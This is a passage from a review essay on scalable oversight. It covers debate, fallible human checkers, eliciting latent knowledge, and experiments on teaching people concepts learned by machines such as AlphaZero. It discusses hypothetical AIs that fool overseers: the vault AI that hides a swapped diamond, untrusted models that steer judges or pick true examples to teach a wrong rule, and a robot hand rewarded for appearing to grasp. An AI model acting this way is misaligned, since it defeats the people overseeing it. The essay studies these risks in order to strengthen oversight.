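Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on the same problem if it treats human judgement as a black box. A substantially better method would have to use information about how people judge, such as whether an explanation can improve a judge's later answers.

A second model may not be necessary. Debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which has reason to be truthful, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on this. They design procedures that need only one model, for cases where human judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern and for cases where the result stays the same if a small share of the judgements behind it change. If that share is 5%, the version that uses the fewest human judgements needs on the order of 20, however large the task. They cite a proof that no such method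 covers every task, because when a result depends on every judgement, somebody has to check them all.

So these methods work best when a conclusion can survive a few errors, and many claims about safety can't. The blood-pressure drug is safe only if it poses no serious danger, and one overlooked enzyme overturns the claim that it is safe, however many other findings support it. A debate that demands stability would protect the judge from this false claim, but it might also reject a true claim about a safe drug unless the prover could find an argument that didn't depend on ruling out the dangers one by one.

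### A person who makes mistakes when checking

Zhang and colleagues treat the person as a fallible checker, whereas in the theory of debate human judgements define what is correct. They need two numbers for each round: q, an upper limit on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c, a lower limit on how often the person performs the check correctly. A false claim fails whenever the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error. This happens with a probability of at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q).

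Suppose a check misses a false claim at most half the time and the person applies the check wrongly at most one time in ten. Then q is 0.5, c is 0.9, and a false claim passes a round at most 55% of the time. It passes ten rounds at most 0.25% of the time (0.55 to the tenth power). Adding the two error rates gives valid but looser limits of 60% for one round and 0.6% for ten, because it double-counts the cases in which the person makes a mistake with a check that would have missed the false claim anyway.

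The same ten rounds can lead the person to reject many true claims, because one failed check means rejection. Even if the model always answers adequately, a person who performs each check correctly 90% of the time is guaranteed only a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of accepting a true claim. Suppose the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. If each check misses half of all false claims, this takes at least five rounds, and the person has to perform each check correctly about 98% of the time.

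People need many more checks when each check is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who randomly checks a conference schedule with 100 requirements, and is right 90% of the time, would need more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% target.

Several small checks can still be better than one large check at catching false claims. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). The person can redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if done correctly but is easy to get wrong, or run five short randomised tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. Under assumed figures for human reliability and the same total effort, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and 3.3% with the five tests. The chance of accepting a correct product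 is at least 94% with the full multiplication and 91% with the tests.

Both limits must hold however the dialogue goes. An untrusted model could steer the person towards harmless questions, or give accurate answers in a form that is hard to check, so a success rate averaged over many people and rounds doesn't establish c. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the checks at random from a list the person wrote before the dialogue began. Nobody has yet measured whether people can do these checks reliably enough.

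Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. These results illustrate how questioning can lose its value on the subjects the judge knows least about, though they don't test the theorems.

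### If machines learn faster than people can

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes the strongest theoretical case against relying on teaching. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Under some plans, the camera would appear to show the diamond in place only because a thief had swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The model that predicts the picture must in some sense contain this information. The goal is to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" honestly. A person who got an honest answer wouldn't need to understand how the theft worked.

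People can supply training answers only for cases they understand. On those cases, a system that reports what the model has worked out about the diamond would do as well as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two systems give different answers only when the person is fooled.

An obvious remedy is to teach people more. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that people could label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that debate, amplification or a similar method has produced capable assistants that describe their findings as honestly as they can.

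They still find a counterexample. Developers train models by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model fits its data. This may reach some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than science, which improves human understanding through changes that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, for instance, might predict how proteins fold, while a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. The vault's AI could then exploit some effect in transistors that people don't understand even after the best teaching their budget allows. The system that only predicts human beliefs would have passed every test in training, and it would report that the diamond was safe.

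This shows that the plan could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a plan if it could plausibly fail. They acknowledge that someone might yet show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. They also require oversight to add only a little to the computation needed for training. If teaching people took ten times as much computation as training the model, the plan would fail their standard, but a cautious developer might still use it.

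They see some hope in giving people the finished model to study. They suggest that discovering the laws behind a simulation of our universe might take tens of thousands of years, but that someone who could watch the simulation run might recognise familiar objects in it within a few years. This again relies on the idea that checking is easier than finding. But the best predictive model may have no part that corresponds to a diamond, or to anything else people care about.

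### True examples from an untrusted teacher

The assistants in that argument are honest, but an untrusted teacher could choose its examples to mislead. Imagine a group of drugs that, at any dose, are harmful if a certain liver enzyme breaks them down and safe if it doesn't. A model teaches a judge with 20 examples, all correctly labeled.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme doesn't break it down | Safe (10 examples) | Safe (no examples) |
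| Enzyme breaks it down | Harmful (no examples) | Harmful (10 examples) |

All 20 examples fit both the rule that drugs are harmful if the enzyme breaks them down and the rule that drugs are harmful at high doses. A judge who has never studied pharmacology will probably find the dose rule more plausible. This judge will seem to have learned from the examples, getting every answer right when tested without the model's help on new drugs of the same two kinds. But when the model claims that a low-dose drug which the enzyme breaks down is safe, the judge will apply the dose rule and agree.

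As with the swapped Lojban words, the error comes from the lesson, not from deference. Only a test on the kinds of drug that the teacher left out would reveal the problem, and a real experimenter may not know which kinds those are. With ten yes-or-no properties instead of two, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 examples leave at least 1,004 of them without an example.

The best protection is to not let the teacher choose the examples. If one drug in ten belongs to the omitted kinds, a random sample of 20 drugs will include at least one of them 88% of the time. A second model could also win a debate by naming a single low-dose drug that caused harm, if it knew of one and the judge could confirm the harm.

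The diamond problem has the same structure with the roles reversed. People teach the machine, but they can't label the cases that would fool them, so they leave those cases out.

### Modelling what the judge believes

Another approach is to leave the judge's mistakes uncorrected and allow for them when interpreting the verdict. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour. If developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the feedback as approval of grasping instead.

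In their model, a person values certain features of what the AI does, and the person's score is the sum of each feature's value times how strongly they believe it is present. Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points to a video in which they believe the hand is only near the ball, and 10 points to one in which they believe it is near the ball and has grasped it. Being near is then worth 2 points and grasping is worth 8. If the hand in the second video had not actually grasped the ball, training should give that behaviour 2 points instead of 10.

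This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. An evaluator who always believes either that both features are present or that neither is would reveal only that the two together are worth 10. As in the drug example, several rules would fit everything the evaluator has seen. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what they observe span all the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that a belief model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true one could. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test this.

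The method could spare the judge a lot of learning, but it recovers the judge's values rather than the facts. Suppose a judge approves the blood-pressure drug because they believe it harms nobody. Developers could infer that the judge wants drugs that harm nobody, but to act on that, they would still have to find out whether this drug harms anyone.

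## Experiments that teach people a concept learned by a machine

In the diamond example, the AI can fool people because it has learned something that would be impractical to teach them. Experiments can partly show how much of what machines learn is this hard to teach, and board games are convenient for such experiments. The best programs play far better than any person, so they have probably learned things that people don't know, and researchers can test whether a lesson worked by giving people new positions to solve.

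Go players seem to have learned from machines already. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recounts anecdotes about AI systems, reports that human play has improved since Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo broke with traditional strategies. But this observation is about players as a whole. Some may have understood the new ideas, while others may have memorised strong moves or practised against better opponents.

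### AlphaZero's lessons for four grandmasters

AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. A journal later published the study as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

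AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network represents a position as a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights that turns those numbers into a single score, and they find the weights in three steps:

1. They take a position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with others that the search rated clearly worse.
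2. They run the positions in each continuation through the network and record the numbers at one layer.
3. They look for the smallest weights v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ holds the numbers for the chosen continuation and z⁻ those for a worse one. "Smallest" means that the absolute values of the weights have the lowest total, which pushes most of the weights to zero.

One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers, but suppose it had only three. The chosen continuation gives (4, 2, 7) and then (3, 5, 8), and the worse one gives (4, 6, 1) and then (5, 5, 2). Only the third number is higher in the chosen continuation at both steps, so a weight on that number alone meets the condition. The number might stand for something AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the space its pieces control. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

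Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, could learn each concept. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The next stage compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters, and kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both stages.

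The 97.6% does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because the discarded candidates included familiar and useless ones. But the grandmasters saw only ideas that a network had learned from a few examples, so their results are weak evidence about whether people could learn the others.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two grandmasters had the same set. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

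| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The 2023 version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king's position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, but the sacrifice would lose without that weakness. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

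Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what the puzzles on this concept have in common, so the grandmasters may have learned a pattern that neither they nor the researchers could fully describe. This fits Barnes's suggestion that examples can convey things that text can't. But a judge who can't state a rule will find it hard to check it for mistakes.

Each player's gain is small, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. If the lesson had made no difference and all the puzzles had been equally hard, luck would produce a rise that large just over 1% of the time. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because the sample is small.

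The grandmasters probably did improve, but perhaps not because they learned these particular concepts. They had just seen a dozen or more surprising solutions, which may have primed them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely in players who routinely look for such moves. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games between the two tests could have helped test this, but the researchers made that comparison only with their neural-network students. The networks that trained on a concept's own examples improved much more than those that trained on random positions.

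A larger gap for oversight is that the grandmasters had no chance to catch AlphaZero making an error. A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster's move matched AlphaZero's, so a player who learned a mistaken idea from AlphaZero would have scored higher for it. This is a sensible way to measure progress in chess, where AlphaZero's move is usually better than a person's. To test whether the lessons help people judge AlphaZero's moves, an experimenter would have to add positions in which a stronger program refutes AlphaZero's move, and see whether the lessons made players better or worse at noticing the error.

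### A strategy that outlasted its machine teachers

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, used a much simpler game than chess, and their study had the control group and large sample that the chess study lacked. They had 1,155 people make ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, where each link added or subtracted points. A player who always takes the best available link can earn at most 2,000 points. To reach the most valuable links, a player must first take three losses of 50 points each, but can then earn 400 points on each of the other seven moves, for a total of 2,650. People tend to avoid losses and rarely find this strategy, but a learning algorithm found it after about five minutes of training.

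Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Everyone in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one of them to learn from. They watched and copied that player's moves on four networks, then solved four new networks alone. Only the second generation could learn directly from a machine.

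In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation. In the other six, at least one person learned it from a machine, but the strategy later died out. Across the later generations, people in the populations that started with machines scored about 309 points more per network. The advantage was still 229 points in the last generation, which had learned only from other people. Between 30% and 50% of people in each of these generations also described the strategy in writing, whereas almost nobody in the other populations did.

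This is good evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine and apply it unaided to new cases. However, Brinkmann and colleagues had to find a task of the right difficulty. In pilot experiments, people discovered simple strategies without help but couldn't learn strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of networks on which avoiding losses would have worked better than seeking them, so participants had little chance to learn when to reject the lesson.

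The participants also knew how well each potential teacher had scored, and 90% of those who could choose a machine did so. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated the experiment with artificial learners, difficult machine discoveries took hold only if the learners copied the best performer, not if they chose a teacher at random. Someone judging an untrusted model's claims usually has no such scores, and wouldn't need to judge the claims if they could already see which were true.

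### When an explanation helps and when it harms

Unlike these two experiments, work on *ultra-strong machine learning* uses explanations in words. It tests whether a machine's explanation makes people better at a task than they would become by learning on their own. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed the term in 1988 as the highest of three standards. A system meets the weak standard if it improves with data, and the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. To be ultra-strong, it must make people measurably better at the task.

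*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect of an explanation by comparing two groups. One group briefly studies examples, and the other also studies an explanation of what the machine learned from them. Both groups then work on new cases. The effect is the mean score of the group that had the explanation minus that of the group that didn't. If the group with the explanation scores 70% and the other scores 60%, the effect is 10 percentage points. If the group with the explanation scores only 55%, the explanation did harm. Participants can't see the explanation during the test, so a positive effect is evidence that they learned from it.

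Ai and colleagues describe the first demonstration, from 2018. People did better on new cases after reading a logic program containing the rules that a machine had learned from the same examples.

Ai and colleagues then looked for explanations that do harm. They used a game in which two players take turns claiming cells on a group of islands, and the first to hold three cells on one island or three with the same resource wins. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. A program learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. The rules rely on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two cells of a possible winning three and the third is still free. One rule is to choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one of them. A longer rule, for positions further from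 victory, is to make a single pair that the opponent must block and that lets you make two pairs on your next turn.

People who received suitable explanations did significantly better than people who learned alone, while those who received unsuitable ones did significantly worse, even though the explanations came from correct rules. Ai and colleagues call the suitable range a "cognitive window" with two limits. An explanation does harm if learning from it means searching through more possible rules than a person's working memory can manage. It brings no benefit if applying the rule takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. Counting pairs, for example, is useful because the player doesn't have to work through every possible reply.

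The order in which people learn things may also matter. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) taught people to merge lists and to sort them, one after the other, and explanations given in sequence helped participants rediscover merge sort, a method that sorts the two halves of a list and then merges them. The same explanation may help or harm people depending on how much they have to hold in mind and what they learned before it, so developers who rely on explanations can't assume that a true one is harmless.

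### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting studies, people wrote the templates for the explanations by hand, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work instead. Participants saw a diagram of an electrical circuit with exactly one faulty gate and had to choose the first test that would let them find the fault in the fewest tests. The best strategy is to choose a test whose possible results divide the suspect gates as evenly as possible.

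Ai, Langer and colleagues scored each choice by how much information it would provide. A test that splits the suspects into two groups provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where p is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit, and one that separates a single gate from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best test available in each circuit counted as 1.

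A learning program derived the strategy from example circuits and expressed it as computer code. Two language models translated the code into English, and a third condensed their versions into an explanation. Other models then graded the explanations for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth. They gave them higher marks than the handmade templates from the earlier experiments on games and sorting, even though those templates had helped people learn. The researchers also read the top quarter themselves and found that, for one of the three learning tasks, some highly rated explanations made the critical mistake of ignoring how the circuit was connected.

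After excluding six people who took too long, the researchers analysed the results of 144 participants. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations by an expert. All three groups got visual feedback during practice. They then answered five questions on circuits, five on finding a blockage in a system of water pipes, and five on finding a number in an ordered list. Dividing the possibilities in half works for all three tasks, so the pipe and list questions tested whether participants could apply that strategy beyond circuits.

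The type of instruction had no significant effect on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). A trial of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the people who practised alone and those who had the models' explanations, so the result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

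Ai, Langer and colleagues then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, those with the expert's short explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those who learned alone. The models' longer explanations gave no detectable advantage over learning alone. The researchers think the extra length and structure, which the grading models rewarded, made these explanations harder to learn from.

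That is plausible given the earlier work on the cognitive window, but the evidence for it is weak. On average, fewer than 20 of these stronger learners received each of the three versions of the lesson, and the researchers chose the subgroups during an exploratory analysis. The expert's explanations also seemed to help stronger learners who read slowly with lists, and those who read quickly with the harder pipe questions. This pattern could reflect a real effect, but it could also be due to chance, because the researchers divided the participants in several ways.

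The language models in this trial date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well teach better. The gap between the grades explanations receive and what people learn from them is a more lasting concern. If a developer trains a model to write explanations that other models rate highly, but never tests them on people, the explanations could earn high ratings without teaching people anything.

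### When the rule changes between subjects

In the circuit trial, the same strategy applied to every task. But a judge who has learned a rule in one setting may apply it in another where it doesn't hold. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) describes an AI that prices small houses at $63,000 per thousand square feet of living area and large ones at $240,000. Someone who learned only the lower rate would badly underestimate the AI's price for a large house.

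Their remedy is to explain how the rules differ. Suppose a person has learned how much weight an AI gives to various symptoms when it estimates the risk of heart disease. The explanation for diabetes then describes which weights to change and by how much, instead of giving a new list. In experiments on disease risk and air pollution, this helped people predict the AI's decisions in the second subject better than separate explanations or an explanation of one subject alone did. It also helped them remember the weights better, although it took more mental effort.

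This suggests that people can learn where a rule stops applying if the teacher tells them. But as in the chess study, participants were scored on how well they matched the machine, so anyone who perfectly learned a faulty weight would have received full marks. An untrusted teacher might also have reason not to mention where the rule stops applying.

### Teaching through conversation

These lessons were all fixed in advance, so participants could not ask about anything they misunderstood. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should teach people about the models themselves through conversation. Interpretability research usually examines a model's internal workings directly. In *agentic* interpretability, the model works out what a person knows and misunderstands, and takes the initiative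 in helping them understand it better. Kim and colleagues imagine a successor to AlphaZero that finds out which sacrifices a chess player already understands, names a new idea, and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone.

One proposed way to test whether a person understands a concept is to ask them to predict its value for new examples. For instance, the concept might be the model's standard for a good answer, and the model might explain that it favours flowery language. The person then reads new answers and predicts which ones the model would rate as good, and the researcher compares these predictions with the model's ratings. If researchers can't obtain the concept's true value for each example, they can measure performance on a task instead, such as by checking whether a chess player's rating rises.

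This proposal has not yet produced the kind of evidence the other studies offer, and Kim and colleagues expect it to be hard to evaluate. Each person's replies change the lesson, which makes experiments difficult to repeat. The researchers suggest using language models in place of pupils during development, but insist on testing with real people in the end. The circuit trial is a reason to take those final tests seriously. A model may also explain itself poorly without any intent to mislead. Models often lack insight into why they succeed or fail, much as native speakers can produce fluent sentences without being able to state the rules of their grammar.

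Prediction tests also measure something different from judgement. A person who can predict every rating understands the model's standard but may not know which parts of it are flawed. This understanding still helps a judge who has some independent idea of what a good answer looks like, because it shows where the model's standard differs from their own.

Kim and colleagues warn that their approach may not suit a model that deceives successfully. A conversation can miss important behaviour, and they think directly examining a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering parts of its network, then checking whether its explanations match the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes it did not control.

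The prediction test itself gives some protection against false descriptions, because it compares a person's predictions with the model's behaviour, not its description of that behaviour. If the model described its standard falsely, people who learned from that description would do badly on the test. But the description could be accurate for ordinary cases while the model behaved differently on cases that nobody thought to include in the test, much as 20 correctly labeled drugs could teach the wrong rule about doses.

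## Studies of what people can judge unaided after AI help

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves knew they were there to learn. A judge who checks a model's claims with the model's help is trying to reach verdicts, and anything they learn about the subject is a by-product. After a few hundred claims, the judge might be much better at the job or might have forgotten how to do it alone. In several experiments that bear on this question, researchers gave people AI help with a task, took it away, and tested them on new cases.

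### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people two meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first without help, got some kind of help or feedback on the second, and answered the third without help, which showed whether they could apply the fact to a new case.

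In some cases the help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Gajos and Mamykina told participants that it was usually but not always right, although it never made a mistake. They varied what it did across three experiments. In the first, it gave a recommendation and an explanation before people chose. In the second, people chose an answer, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their minds. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured. Each experiment also included two kinds of feedback without AI. People learned whether their answer was right, either with or without a short explanation.

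We measure learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, (after − before) / (1 − before). Someone who goes from half right to two-thirds right scores 0.33.

| What the AI gave | Learning with the AI | Learning from feedback with an explanation | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before the choice | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
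| Recommendation and explanation after a first choice | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

People used the recommendations. In the first experiment, they improved about twice as much on the current question with the AI as without it. But on the next question about the same fact, they did no better than people who had only been told "right" or "wrong", even though people learned from the same explanation when they received it as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina think that people who already have an answer see no need to work through the reasons for it.

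In the second experiment, people committed to an answer before they read the explanation, just as they did with ordinary feedback, but they still learned nothing extra. So making people think first was not enough. Perhaps they treated the recommendation as something to accept or reject and skipped the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may read feedback on their own performance more carefully than optional advice from a computer.

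No single experiment compared explanations with and without a recommendation, so the main conclusion rests on a comparison between different groups of people. Most participants were volunteers in the first experiment and paid in the third. But Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with volunteers only and got the same result, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference. The screen design might explain it, because green arrows pointed at the explanation when it appeared alone and at the recommended answer otherwise. The final questions also came within minutes of the help, so how long the learning lasted is unknown.

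A developer could show the judge an explanation, ask what follows from it, and only then reveal the model's claim for them to judge. These experiments didn't test that order. Because the Meal Assistant was always right, they also don't show what people would have learned from a false explanation.

### Explaining why a likely answer is wrong

A recommendation may do less damage if the explanation addresses what the person was likely to think. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people who had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and retired, gets little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists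 all the reasons pilates suits her. A participant given a *contrastive* explanation reads that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

Buçinca and colleagues built two formulas to predict the tempting wrong answer. Each scores how well an exercise matches a character's fitness, goals and preferences. They fitted one formula's weights to an expert's choices and the other's to ordinary people's choices. For the contrast, they used the exercise that the second formula ranked highest, excluding the one the AI recommended. A language model then described how this exercise differed from the AI's recommendation.

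Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI, then five more alone. The results for the last five, adjusted for how well people did at the start, were:

| Help during the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% |
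| Contrast with a predicted wrong answer | 47% |

People shown predicted contrasts outscored those shown ordinary explanations by less than half a question out of five, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons). People shown ordinary explanations scored higher than those with no help, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparisons with no help may slightly overstate the benefit of AI help, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI.

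This result is more encouraging for oversight than the nutrition experiments, because people saw a recommendation every time and were still better at the task afterwards. It also suggests that fixed explanations, like those in the circuit trial, might teach little because they may mostly cover things the reader never doubted.

However, contrastive explanations didn't make people better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. On the four of 14 questions that the AI got wrong, people chose its answer 58% of the time, whether they saw ordinary explanations or predicted contrasts. Across all the groups with AI, 14% of answers to those questions were correct, compared with 29% among people who had no AI.

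The mistakes were designed to be hard to catch. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that ordinary people were most likely to choose, which confirmed a misconception many participants already had. The contrastive explanation then gave reasons against some other wrong answer. A model trained on human writing might well make such mistakes.

People also made these mistakes while they were still learning. Buçinca and colleagues didn't bring the AI back after the last five questions, so the experiment can't show whether the people who had learned most would have caught more of its errors afterward. One more block of questions with the AI, some with wrong recommendations, would be enough to test the third of the four requirements directly.

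Among people who had AI help, how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so they could not have judged their own progress very well.

### A month of discussing the news with a chatbot

The study closest to the job of judging claims, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), was much longer, following 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants decided whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone. Rani and colleagues had removed six of the original 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them in testing.

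Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations, but accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline was on fake news, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. People recognised real news about as well as before.

The scores from the start of each session make it less likely that a month of AI help made people much worse at spotting falsehoods, as the fall in scores after the conversations would suggest on its own. Before using the chatbot that day, people were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Any lasting change in skill should show up in these scores, but none was detectable. The steeper fall after the conversations may reflect tiredness, or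 a habit of relying on the chatbot that wore off between sessions.

The study also had no group that judged the news for a month without AI. Participants may have become bored, or the later fakes may have been harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. The firmest conclusion is that three sessions with a persuasive and accurate chatbot did not visibly improve people's own judgement.

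Many participants nonetheless believed the AI had taught them. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical at first but changed their minds. One said the AI had taught them to check whether other credible sources carried the same story. That is a good rule, but a test that asks people to judge a headline and a picture may not measure whether they have learned it.

Guiding questions from the chatbot might work better. In the conversations, people who got more of them tended to do worse on fakes while the chatbot was present (r = −0.18) and better on new fakes afterwards (r = 0.29). Rani and colleagues calculated many correlations, and the one for later accuracy only just passes the usual threshold for significance. But it fits the nutrition experiments, in which people learned when they had to finish the reasoning themselves.

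### Trials in schools and at work

Larger trials of learning in general have mostly tested whether people can solve problems, rather than whether they can judge someone else's solution. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who could use GPT-4 freely got grades 48% higher on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% lower when they later had to work without it.

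Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and held back the answers. Their practice grades were 127% better. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that on the test afterwards, they did about as well as students who had practised on their own. The hints avoided the harm to test scores but did not improve them.

Adults in demanding jobs showed much the same pattern. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave data science problems to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had little or no coding experience. Half learned to use ChatGPT for technical problems, and the others learned to use ordinary online resources. Among the 487 who finished, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. When both groups then answered five technical questions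 without ChatGPT, they did equally well.

Five questions after a few hours of work is a weak test, and the comparison group had been using materials made for learning. Another result matters more for oversight. Wiles and colleagues also asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems, including four that it couldn't solve. Those who had been using ChatGPT had just spent hours on tasks it would get wrong by itself, yet they rated GPT-4's chance of solving these four problems 5 to 10 points higher than the others did.

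Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested skills needed to supervise AI-written code. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library unfamiliar to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about bugs. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

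How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. In three, people stayed mentally involved, for example by asking for explanations or asking only conceptual questions, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. But the AI group had only 26 people across all six patterns, and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been people who would have learned more anyway.

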